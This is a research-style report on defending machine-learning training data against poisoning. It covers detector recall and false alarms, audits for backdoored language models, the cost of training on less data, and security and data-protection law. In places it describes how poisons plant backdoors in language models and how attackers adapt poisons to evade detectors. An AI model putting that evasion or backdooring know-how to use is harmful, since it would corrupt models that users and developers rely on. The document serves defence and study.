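A developer could discard all 100,225 flagged records, which would remove 0.1% of the data and leave 25 poisoned records. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor that made the model output gibberish.

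A reviewer who reads only flagged records needs to check about 1,300 to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, compared with 1.2 million for a reviewer who samples the whole dataset at random.

A 0.1% loss may do more harm than it first appears to if false alarms fall mostly on one type of data. If all 100,000 false alarms came from a group of 500,000 records in a rare dialect, the developer would lose a fifth of that group. Li and colleagues warn that unequal removal rates across sources can change the make-up of a dataset, so a developer should check where the discarded records came from.

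Low precision is much worse when the aim is to accuse someone. Only about one flagged record in 445 is poisoned. If false alarms are random, an honest contributor who supplied 1,000 records has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged. Li and colleagues caution against treating removal as proof that a contributor acted maliciously.

Many flagged records from one contributor would be stronger evidence of manipulation than a single flagged record, but an unusual writing style or camera could also cause many flags. Before accusing anyone, an investigator would need to examine the records, check their provenance and ideally show that they change a model's behaviour. Even then, the contributor may have unknowingly passed on data that someone else poisoned.

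### Why the assumed recall is the weak point

A developer can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on trusted data. To measure recall, the developer needs poisoned examples, and the only ones available come from known attacks. A detector that catches 90% of those may catch no examples from a new kind of attack.

The table below uses recall figures from different tests to show how recall affects the number of poisons that survive. It assumes that the attacker plants 250 poisons, except in the last column, which gives the number the attacker would need to plant for 250 to survive.

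| Recall | Where the figure comes from | Poisons left | Poisons needed for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.4% | TraceGuard's average | 4 | 15,600 |
| 90% | The example above | 25 | 2,500 |
| 46.9% | VDC's average | 133 | 470 |
| 38.8% | CVDD's best result | 153 | 410 |
| 0% | An attack the detector can't recognise | 250 | 250 |

VDC's average recall of 46.9% can be misleading because its recall varied widely between attacks. It caught nearly all of the poisons in some attacks and none in another, so an attacker who happened to choose that last method could expect VDC to miss every poison.

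The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic too. At TraceGuard's average of 5.4%, the developer would discard 5.4 million honest records, and only about one in 22,000 flagged records would be poisoned. TraceGuard's recall might also be much lower in such a large dataset, because the poison rate would be far below the rates at which it worked.

### If attackers know the detector

Attackers who know how a detector works can often write poisons that it misses, but those poisons may be less effective. NIST describes a trade-off between an attack's success and how hard it is to detect. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, poisons adapted to TraceGuard reduced its recall to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any defence also fell, from 87% to 8%. The success rates of other attacks fell less when they were adapted.

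Combining detectors makes evasion harder, provided they rely on different assumptions. If two detectors each catch 90% of poisons and their mistakes are independent, removing everything that either one flags leaves 1% of the poisons but roughly doubles the false alarms. Two detectors that both look for unusual text tend to miss the same poisons, so the second may add very little.

A developer can also combine warning signs without deleting any records, so false alarms don't remove honest ones. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, give each record a risk score based on several indicators. They use the scores to decide which of several models train on each record, and the models then vote on each prediction. In their tests on tabular data with flipped labels, this worked better than existing voting methods, which assign records at random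 or by a hash, as long as the training set was sufficiently robust. However, it may not offer the same guarantee as hash-based voting. Each risk score depends on the whole training set, so one poisoned record might change which models train on other records.

Keeping a poison detector private prevents attackers from testing poisons against it in advance. They can still submit poisons and see whether the released model changes, but that is slower and less certain. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the detector works, unless the developer shares it with an auditor in confidence.

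Some defences don't depend on finding poisons. Partition voting guarantees a prediction against a limited number of poisons, whatever they look like. Khaddaj and colleagues explain that this number is often small because many useful features appear in only a few training examples, so models trained on separate parts of the data may never learn them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* suggests oblivious defence, which removes backdoors without detecting them, for cases where the defender can't obtain representative examples of the trigger.

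### Who can carry out an audit?

The developer is in the best position to audit a dataset, because it has all the records and can train models on them. Training a large language model once to find poisoned records and again without them may cost too much. A small model trained on the same data might be enough for some audits, since Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant the same backdoor in small and large models. But Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison, so a small model could miss a backdoor that a larger one would learn.

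A supplier can check its own records before delivery and may be the only party that knows who contributed them. It can use outlier removal, language models as judges or methods like TraceGuard without access to the developer's model. But it can't see patterns that span several suppliers, and it may have a commercial reason not to report a problem.

An outside auditor can be more independent but depends on the access it gets:

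| Auditor | Access needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full dataset, provenance records and enough computing power to train models | May have a reason to overlook problems |
| Supplier | Its own records and contributors' identities | Can't see other suppliers' data or the final model |
| Outside auditor with the dataset | Full dataset, hashes and provenance records, and ideally the model | Must trust or verify that the dataset is complete |
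| Outside auditor with only the model | The model's parameters, or at least the ability to send it many inputs | Usually can't identify individual poisons |

An auditor should ask for the full dataset, because a random sample may contain no poisoned examples. The auditor should also compare the dataset's hashes with those the developer recorded just before training. Otherwise, the developer could hand over a cleaner version than the one it trained on. If the data is sensitive, the auditor can run the checks on the developer's own systems, which avoids creating another copy that someone could steal or alter.

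An auditor who has only the model can look for signs of poisoning in its behaviour. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger, but NIST notes that they generally assume it is a fixed pattern. Others train a second model to recognise backdoored models, which requires thousands of examples.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents an audit for language models that may have learned biased answers for one task. The audit tries to identify the task, test for poisoning and extract the biased content. It was evaluated on 108 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 honest examples from 20 tasks, plus poisons that made up 1.0% to 4.8% of the training set. The evaluation also included clean models trained on honest examples of the target task, to check whether the audit would mistake ordinary training on a task for poisoning.

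An auditor may also want to know whether a developer trained on a particular suspicious document. Methods exist for inferring this from the model, but *WildTrace* (2026) found that their apparent accuracy depends heavily on how they are tested. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an open model, Olmo 3, on 10,000 examples and tried to detect which coding examples it had seen. The results changed when the unseen examples came from a different subject. A method can seem to recognise training data when it is only distinguishing code from ordinary questions, so an auditor should compare the suspicious document with similar ones that the developer definitely did not use.

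## How much performance is lost by training on less data?

Randomly discarding half of a language model's training text makes the model noticeably worse, by about 12% on one common measure in the example below. Developers can recover most of that loss by training on the remaining text twice. With careful selection, they can get a better model from a tenth of the data. But good average scores can hide large losses for rare groups, languages and topics.

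### What halving the data costs

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss falls as the training set grows, but with diminishing returns. Researchers usually describe this with a power law:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by the limited amount of data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that when only the amount of data varied, a power law's average squared error was about 24 times smaller than the best exponential curve's.

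*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi et al., 2026) fits this formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on text from FineWeb. For a single pass through the data, the fitted values are $E = 1.84$, $A = 217$, $\alpha = 0.300$, $B = 4{,}964$ and $\beta = 0.427$. Halving $D$ multiplies the last term by $2^{0.427}$, or about 1.34, whatever the dataset's original size.

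They also measured what happens when a model trains on the same text several times. If the dataset has $U$ different tokens and the model makes $R$ extra passes through it, then $D = U(1 + R)$, as if the repeated text were new. The formula then adds a penalty for overfitting:

$$P\,R^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

The fitted values are $P = 3.27 \times 10^{-7}$, $\delta = 1.675$, $\gamma = 0.636$ and $\kappa = 1.345$. Because $\delta$ is greater than 1, each extra pass over the data adds a larger penalty than the one before. Larger models and smaller datasets also increase the penalty.

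The table applies both formulas to a model with 250 million parameters. Perplexity is $e^L$, so lower is better.

| Different tokens | Share kept | Loss after one pass | Perplexity after one pass | Perplexity if the model repeats the data until it has processed 6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 100% | 2.82 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 3 billion | 50% | 2.94 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 3.09 | 22.0 | 16.9 |
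| 600 million | 10% | 3.37 | 29.2 | 18.2 |

On these estimates, a developer could discard three-quarters of the text and lose almost no performance, as long as they used as much compute for training as before. The figures for repeating 3 billion and 1.5 billion tokens are extrapolations, because the experiments with repetition used at most 800 million unique tokens. The drawback for security is that training also repeats any poisoned text that remains.

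A larger model trained for fewer passes can make better use of a small dataset. With 250 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, Lovelace and colleagues reached a perplexity of 22.9 by training a 700-million-parameter model for five passes. A 280-million-parameter model trained for 12 passes reached a worse perplexity of 25.3.

The numbers depend on the set-up. With stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), $\beta$ rose to 0.525, so halving the data would increase the last term by 44% instead of 34%. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to two sets of training runs on Wikipedia text that combined model and dataset sizes differently. The fitted value of $A$ was about 4.3 million for one set and 239 for the other. A fit from another team's training runs is therefore not a reliable basis for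 deciding how much data to discard.

### When a tenth of the data gives a better model

The power law assumes that the discarded text is as useful as the text that remains. Web text varies so much in quality that developers who choose which text to keep can often lose less performance than the power law predicts.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models on different selections from Common Crawl. They scored documents with a simple classifier and kept only the highest-scoring ones. Their main measure, Core, averages scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a similar selection of pages that a classifier rated as educational.

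Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) cut much further in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They started with DCLM-Baseline, the top 10% from *DataComp-LM*, and kept only one copy of each document that had at least seven near-identical copies. This removed over 96% of the documents.

| Selection | Model size | Data kept | Score with selection | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DataComp-LM* classifier | 7 billion | 20% | Core 38.7 | 36.9 |
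| *DataComp-LM* classifier | 7 billion | 15% | Core 39.8 | 36.9 |
| *DataComp-LM* classifier | 7 billion | 10% | Core 41.0 | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.71 billion | 9% | ARC (science questions) 57% | 46% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.71 billion | 9% | MMLU (exam questions) 37% | 33% |
| Most-copied documents | 7 billion | Under 4% | Core 45.8 | 44.4 |

(The 36.9 is for RefinedWeb, a published dataset that the *DataComp-LM* team closely reproduced before applying its classifier.)

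In every row, both models trained on the same number of tokens and selection changed only which text they trained on, so these results don't contradict the power law. They show that a developer with far more text than they can use can discard the worst of it without losing performance.

Newer experiments have mostly produced similar results. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a 1.34-billion-parameter model scored 58.1 when trained on selected text and 55.6 when trained on a random sample from the same source. *TBDFiltering* (2026) also reports that models trained on 172 billion tokens did better on eight tasks when the text was selected rather than randomly sampled. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports higher average scores, in single runs, from training on its own selection of educational pages than from training on FineWeb-Edu.

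Some of the advantage may disappear later in development. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared 1-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning and found that models pretrained on RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM scored within a point of each other in all four task categories. This is fairly good news for a defender who wants to filter strictly, because the choice of web data made little difference.

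Selecting data badly can produce a worse model than not selecting at all. Of the seven methods that *DataComp-LM* tested on 1-billion-parameter models, three led to lower scores than training on unselected data. One of the three ranked pages by how many others linked to them, which might seem a sensible measure of trust. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes a deduplication step that removed 90% of one old crawl. The 10% it kept was worse than the text it removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords.

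Selecting data for performance is also different from selecting it for security. The best *DataComp-LM* classifier was trained partly on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, which served as examples of good text. Using Wikipedia as the example of good text instead lowered the Core score from 41.0 to 35.7. Anyone can write in the style of a helpful Reddit post, so a classifier that improves the model could also favour well-written poisoned text.

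Adding trusted sources doesn't always improve performance. In *DataComp-LM*, replacing a third of a weak web dataset with text from Wikipedia, books and similar sources raised the Core score by 2.2 points, but doing the same to DCLM-Baseline lowered it by 1.2 points.

### Why the best filter depends on the computing budget

Suppose a strict filter leaves 200 billion tokens. A developer with enough compute to train on 100 billion tokens has more filtered text than it can use, so adding worse text would only displace better text. If the developer had enough compute for 10 trillion tokens, it would have to repeat the filtered text 50 times, and the model might learn more from mediocre text it hasn't seen.

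*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimated how the best share of data to keep grows with the computing budget $C$. The share grew as $C^{0.25}$ for one collection of web text and as $C^{0.14}$ for another, so ten times as much computing would increase it by 78% and 38% respectively. The paper predicted that the best share at $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations would be the top 30% of the first collection and the top 10% of the second. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after allowing for random variation between runs, and suggested that the earlier result depended on extrapolation.

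Repetition lets a developer keep a strict filter for longer. Fang and colleagues trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on 252 billion tokens in total, using smaller and smaller parts of DCLM-Baseline:

| Passes through the data | Different tokens | Core, usual weight decay | Core, best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 |
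| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Cutting the data by 90% therefore lowered performance by less than 3 points with the right training settings, and by about 6 without them. Ten passes through DCLM-Baseline also gave better results than a single pass through the RefinedWeb data it came from, which is ten times larger.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They then trained models of several sizes for as long as it helped. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than with unfiltered text. The unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss for models with 330 million parameters or more.

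The two results are compatible because the comparisons treated computation differently. Fang and colleagues compared many passes through the good text with one pass through everything, using the same amount of computation for each. Mohri and colleagues allowed repetition in both cases and almost ignored how much computation training took. Their strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so even a small model had to train on them an enormous number of times. Fang and colleagues also expect the less strictly filtered dataset to perform better when data is much scarcer than computing power.

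No developer is likely to have enough compute soon for training on the whole web to beat training on filtered data. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would start to beat using RefinedWeb's filters at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest training runs. They extrapolated this figure from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so it could be very inaccurate.

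Large models may be vulnerable to poisoned text even if they tolerate other kinds of bad data. Mohri and colleagues added random strings of letters and word-shuffled documents to training data, and found that larger models coped with both. The models even learned something from the shuffled documents, since "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. But the researchers expect that a model would learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if enough documents said so. When they checked Common Crawl pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. A poisoner would try to change that ratio for a chosen topic.

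Removing the filters would make poisoning easier, since Dolma 3's filters removed most pages containing the comments Graf and colleagues planted. A developer with a very large computing budget may therefore have to choose between getting the best score on clean text and keeping filters that remove most planted comments.

### Coarser features and fewer records

In *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020) measured how far they could drop or coarsen the features in tables of personal data before a model's predictions changed. They trained three types of classifier on each of four datasets, which had between 8 and 43 features.

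The method trains a decision tree to imitate the original model. The tree's branching points, such as "older than 40", show which distinctions affect the model's predictions, and the method uses them to group values into ranges. If the model's predictions on the coarser data are still accurate enough, the method removes branches to widen the ranges. If not, it restores the original values of one feature at a time, starting with the one whose coarsening hides the least information per point of accuracy lost.

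They measured relative accuracy, which is the share of the original predictions that stay the same. One dataset came from a social survey, and the model had to predict how happy people's marriages were. For a neural network, the results were:

| | Original data | No predictions change | 2% of predictions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Exact | Dropped | Dropped |
| General happiness | Exact | Two groups | Two groups |
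| Race | Exact | Exact | Two groups |
| Work status | Exact | Exact | Five groups |
| Age | Exact | Exact | 54 ranges |
| Distinct records out of 2,446 | 2,085 | 2,054 | 222 |

The model did not need marital status at all, and privacy improved greatly with a 2% change in predictions. Accuracy might have fallen by less than two points, because the model was right only 67% of the time to begin with and some of the changed predictions may have corrected mistakes.

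The survey data could be coarsened the most and a set of loan records the least, although coarsening some of the loan features seemed to make the predictions slightly more accurate. Goldsteen and colleagues had already cut the loan data from 144 features to 43 for practical reasons, such as too many missing values. The experiment doesn't show how that much larger cut affected accuracy.

These figures are for data that people submit to get a prediction. The original models trained on exact values, so the experiment doesn't measure how much performance is lost by training on coarser data, and this kind of coarsening can't keep poisons out of the training set. It might disable some backdoors, though. If each feature had wide ranges, a trigger as small as Meymani and Razavi-Far's would leave most values in the same range, so most of the trigger would never reach the model. But an attacker who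 knew the ranges could choose a larger change.

A hospital could decide how many records to collect by fitting a power law to its own results. Suppose it trains models on samples of different sizes and finds that the error rate, in per cent, is roughly $8 + 200/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ records. (These numbers are invented.) The error would be 10% with 10,000 records, 9% with 40,000 and 8.6% with 100,000. The last 60,000 records would reduce the error by less than half a percentage point, which may be too little to justify collecting them, although stopping at 40,000 would also weaken a partition vote.

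### Who bears the loss

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to what people in small groups lose. When Goldsteen and colleagues removed all the information from every feature, some models still had a relative accuracy of 80%, meaning that they gave the same prediction as before in 80% of cases. Those models were predicting the most common answer for everyone, so they were wrong for everyone whose correct answer was different.

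Rare cases can also disappear before training starts. Goldsteen and colleagues removed records whose label was missing or too rare, including two of the 12,960 records in a dataset of nursery-school applications. If those two were the only examples of a rare outcome, the model could never predict it, but overall accuracy could hardly change because they make up less than 0.02% of the data.

When web text is filtered, the losses depend on what the filter was designed to select. The educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu favoured pages about teaching and history and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. *The FineWeb Datasets* measured how well models trained with and without this filter predicted text from different sources. The filter improved predictions for Wikipedia and academic papers but worsened them for tweets in African American English, a loss that a developer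 would miss by looking only at the rise in exam scores.

A filtering rule that works in one language can remove far too much text in another. For example, a rule that expects most lines to end with a full stop might suit English but not a language that uses a different mark or none. *FineWeb2* (2025) tested several ways of adjusting filters to each language and ruled out some combinations because a single filter would have removed over 75% of the data in at least one language.

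The power law gives a rough idea of how unequal the effect could be. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of all text but only 20% of the text in a minority dialect. With $\beta = 0.427$, the part of the loss caused by too little data rises by about 5% overall but roughly doubles for the dialect. This assumes that the model learns the dialect only from text written in it. In practice, related text would probably make the increase smaller.

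More computing power may not close such a gap. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered out text on one subject and found that, as intended, the models' loss on that subject fell more slowly as computing budgets grew. A filter that removes a dialect by accident could have the same effect.

Poison detectors add to this problem when their false alarms fall mostly on unusual but honest data. Staab and colleagues mention that developers who minimise data can measure fairness as well as accuracy. A developer could at least report accuracy and the share of records removed for each group. They could also exempt small groups from automatic removal if people can check those groups' records by hand, since an attacker could otherwise disguise poisons as data from an exempt group.

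### Measuring accuracy and attack success together

The experiments in this section measured performance on clean data, whereas most poisoning experiments keep the dataset fixed or add clean data without measuring how much it helps the model. Hoang's simulations, which produced U-shaped error curves, and Meymani and Razavi-Far's tests of feature reduction are partial exceptions. Results from separate experiments are hard to combine because the models, data and training methods differ.

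Two published formulas can give a rough idea of the trade-off between backdoor risk and performance. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 100,000 records, including 20 poisons, and the developer keeps a random subset. The table uses Souly and colleagues' formula for backdoor success and Lovelace and colleagues' exponent for the performance lost by training on less data. In the last column, the attacker inserts all 20 poisons after the developer has reduced the dataset.

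| Share kept | Loss from too little data, compared with the full dataset | Attack success, poisons present before the cut | Attack success, poisons inserted after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 times | 49% | 49% |
| 50% | 1.34 times | 8% | 51% |
| 25% | 1.81 times | Under 1% | 52% |
| 10% | 2.68 times | Under 1% | 55% |

If the poisons are already in the data, halving it seems worth the lost performance, but cutting further achieves very little. If the attacker can still add poisons, training on less data lowers performance and slightly reduces security. These numbers aren't a sound basis for a real decision, since one formula comes from fine-tuning and the other from pretraining.

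A team could produce a proper version of this table for its own system:

1. Choose several amounts of data to keep, such as 100%, 50%, 25% and 10%.
2. Choose the ways of cutting to compare, such as random removal, a quality filter and dropping the least trusted source.
3. Plant a fixed number of test poisons before the cut, then repeat the experiment with the poisons inserted afterwards.
4. Train several models for each combination, using different random seeds, and train matching models without poisons.
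5. Measure accuracy on clean data, both overall and for each important group.
6. Measure how often the attack works, and subtract how often the clean models show the same behaviour by chance.
7. Plot accuracy against attack success, with one line for each way of cutting and a label on each point for the amount of data kept.

A good method of removing training data would sharply reduce attack success with little change in accuracy. A team comparing methods should also let its simulated attacker adapt to each one, since poisons written to pass a quality filter could make the filter's results worse than those of random removal.

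If the team holds the total amount of training constant as the dataset shrinks, each example is repeated more often, which should help accuracy but may also strengthen the poisons. Training for one pass at every dataset size would avoid this repetition but exaggerate the performance lost by using less data. Running both versions would show how much of any change in attack success comes from repetition.

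Testing four amounts of data, three ways of cutting it, two times of attack and three seeds means training 72 poisoned models and up to 36 clean ones. A hospital could afford this for a tabular model, but a developer could not afford it for a large language model. The developer could use small models instead, though the attack rates might then be too low. Three seeds are also too few to show that a cut has stopped an attack. If a backdoor takes hold in none of the three runs, its true chance of taking hold could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence), so the team should run more seeds for the amount of data it plans to keep.

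## What do the law and official security guidance ask for?

Security guidance on data poisoning mainly recommends that organisations check where their data comes from and whether anyone has changed it. Some of it also recommends data minimisation, but without measuring how much this helps. Data protection law requires minimisation, but only for personal data and for privacy reasons. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures against poisoning where appropriate. It also requires representative datasets, which can mean collecting more data.

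### What the security agencies recommend

The joint guidance that the NSA and its partner agencies published in May 2025 is advice, not law. CISA, one of the US agencies involved, announced it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* and encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow it.

The agencies divide an AI system's life into six stages and list data minimisation as one of seven security measures for the stage when an organisation collects and processes data. They list maliciously modified data as a risk at the same stage, but they don't explain how minimisation would reduce that risk or report any tests of it. Several of the other measures, such as encryption and anonymisation, mainly keep data secret, so the agencies may have had privacy in mind.

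Their detailed advice is about checking data. Before accepting a dataset, an organisation should verify as far as possible that the data contains nothing malicious or inaccurate, and should not store anything suspicious. Before each training run, it should check the database's digital certificate. If the check fails, it should stop the run and audit the whole database.

The agencies also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak guarantee, because a supplier who has never checked for poisoned data could honestly give it.

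The agencies give their strictest advice for web-crawled data. It has no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no original version to compare with, so they suggest checking that sources agree. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Like a cap on the data from each website, this may not stop an attacker who comments on many sites, and it would also discard legitimate material that appears only once.

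The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid using it for now. This may be their strongest call for holding less data, although they don't describe it as minimisation.

### Advice that conflicts with the evidence

For poisoned data, the agencies recommend removing anomalies, filtering the data before every training run, and combining the predictions of several models. If there are only a few poisoned examples, they also recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber them, so that the model "forgets" them.

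That last recommendation conflicts with minimisation, and the evidence for it is mixed. It makes some sense against attacks on a model's overall performance, where the poison rate seems to matter. But Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times more clean data barely changed the number of poisons a backdoor needed. The agencies suggest creating the extra data by making slightly altered copies of existing records. This could also copy any poisons the developer hasn't yet found.

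The agencies' advice on recognising an attack could also miss gradual poisoning. Data often changes naturally over time, which is known as data drift, and the agencies suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but Rubinstein and colleagues' attack on network detectors succeeded by increasing traffic a little each week.

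The agencies consider it currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and they describe the task as "a best-effort endeavor".

### Using less data to avoid untrusted sources

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comes closer to recommending minimisation as a defence against poisoning. Its *Machine learning principles* (updated in May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK*) advises developers to use untrusted data only as a last resort, partly because researchers have tested methods for detecting poisoned data mainly in academic settings. The NCSC suggests that developers consider training on limited or synthetic (artificially generated) data instead.

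This fits the earlier argument that dropping a source removes its poisons without anyone having to recognise them. However, the NCSC recommends using less untrusted data, not less data in general, so its advice does not support randomly deleting records from trusted sources.

Some guidance favours synthetic data, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to prefer real data because generated data can introduce bias. The NCSC and NSA also endorsed the Centre's guidance. A developer could follow both recommendations by using synthetic data only when the alternative is an untrusted source.

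The Australian guidance also recommends quarantining outside data on isolated systems and testing it before moving it to internal ones. It advises removing unnecessary data too, but to limit what an attacker could extract from a model rather than to prevent poisoning.

The NCSC also recommends vetting the people who label data. Where that isn't feasible, an organisation can split up the dataset so that no single labeller has access to all of it. This limits how much data one person can alter, though the organisation still holds the same amount.

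The NIST taxonomy leaves more decisions to the organisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences and their limitations but do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on how people use the system. Organisations are not legally required to follow NIST's advice.

### What the GDPR requires

Four of the GDPR's principles, all in Article 5, are relevant to poisoning:

| Principle | What it requires for personal data | How it could help against poisoning |
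|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Use only what the purpose needs | Fewer fields and records that someone could alter |
| Accuracy | Take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data | Altered records need correcting once someone finds them |
| Storage limitation | Keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs | Less time to tamper with stored records |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Protect data against unauthorised processing, loss and damage | Directly covers tampering with stored records |

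The last principle is the most useful here. If an intruder changes patients' diagnoses in the hospital's database, this is a personal data breach under the GDPR, even if the intruder steals nothing. The hospital must report the breach to the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

The main limitation is that the GDPR covers only personal data, and poisons often contain none. A planted comment praising one aircraft maker over another need not mention any person. Records of invented patients probably aren't personal data either, although a hospital that can't recognise them would have to treat them as personal data. A developer could remove every name and email address from a web crawl and still leave most of the poisons in.

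The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that adversarial examples might not raise data protection concerns if they don't involve personal data. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to mislead a trained model, but the same reasoning seems to apply to poisoned training data.

### How the UK regulator applies minimisation

UK law uses the same wording on minimisation as the EU regulation. The ICO stresses that the wording doesn't ban large datasets, because an organisation may process whatever personal data its purpose requires. But it warns that data scientists may collect as much as possible by default, and says organisations must consider minimisation from the design phase.

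The ICO's toolkit for auditing AI systems turns this into practical checks:

- **Features:** is each one relevant, and would a postcode give the same result as a full address?
- **Records:** would fewer of them produce the same results?
- **Duplicates:** are there unnecessary copies that the organisation could delete?
- **Retention:** is any training data out of date and no longer useful for predictions?

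These checks test whether the data is useful, but a defender against poisoning also needs to know who could have altered it. The checks could therefore accept a useful answer from the hospital's open online survey and reject a laboratory result that is less useful but more trustworthy.

The toolkit also recommends logging changes to personal data and automatically checking the quality and integrity of new data. The ICO presents both measures as ways to avoid unnecessary processing, but they could also reveal tampering.

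More recently, the ICO has warned about poisoning directly. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the regulator's advice, includes attempts to corrupt training data among the threats. In *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), the ICO expects organisations that use or store personal data to have the five technical controls in Cyber Essentials, a UK security scheme. These basic controls can help keep intruders out of the hospital's database, but they won't stop someone from lying in its survey.

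The current version of the ICO's main AI guidance, *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, dates from March 2023. It is still available but is due for replacement. The ICO's *About this guidance* explains that the guidance isn't a statutory code, so organisations can ignore its good-practice recommendations if they find another way to comply with the law.

The law has also changed since 2023. The ICO's summary *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*, updated in June 2026, confirms that all of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that the Information Commissioner has had a duty to prepare a statutory code on AI since 12 May 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the code is not expected to take effect before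 2027. The minimisation principle still applies, but guidance on following it may change.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants and some that form part of medical devices. The articles don't apply directly to general-purpose language models, which have separate rules, so much of the evidence about poisoned web text concerns models outside the articles' scope.

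Article 10 requires training, validation and testing datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. The developer must also have suitable practices for managing data, covering where it came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, whether there is enough of it, and whether it contains harmful biases or gaps. Most of these are curation duties that could help expose poisoned data, although the article is mainly about data quality and bias.

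Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning. It doesn't specify which measures or how many poisoned examples a system must withstand. A developer might use provenance checks, partition voting or fewer data sources, but would need to show that the choice suited the risk.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the 2026 Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's disease model if it counts as a medical device that needs independent assessment. The GDPR already applies to the patients' data.

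### Should the hospital keep ethnicity data?

The hospital must decide whether to record patients' ethnicity. The GDPR gives this information extra protection, so the hospital needs a specific legal justification as well as a need for the data. Article 10 of the AI Act gives the hospital a reason to record it, because the hospital has to consider whether its data represents the patients the model will serve and whether the model is biased against any of them.

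Suppose one ethnic group makes up 5% of patients, and poisoned records double the model's error rate for that group from 10% to 20%. The overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%. Without ethnicity data, the hospital would probably miss the problem. It also couldn't easily tell whether a poison detector was wrongly discarding that group's records.

The hospital has three main options:

| Choice | Can it compare results between groups? | Could a poisoner use the field? |
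|---|---|---|
| Don't record ethnicity | No | No |
| Store it separately and use it only for testing | Yes | Not as a model input, but false entries could distort the tests |
| Use it as a model input | Yes | Yes |

Separate storage seems the best compromise unless ethnicity clearly improves the medical predictions. The hospital could also test a sample of patients instead of recording everyone's ethnicity, but the sample might include too few patients from small groups for a reliable result.

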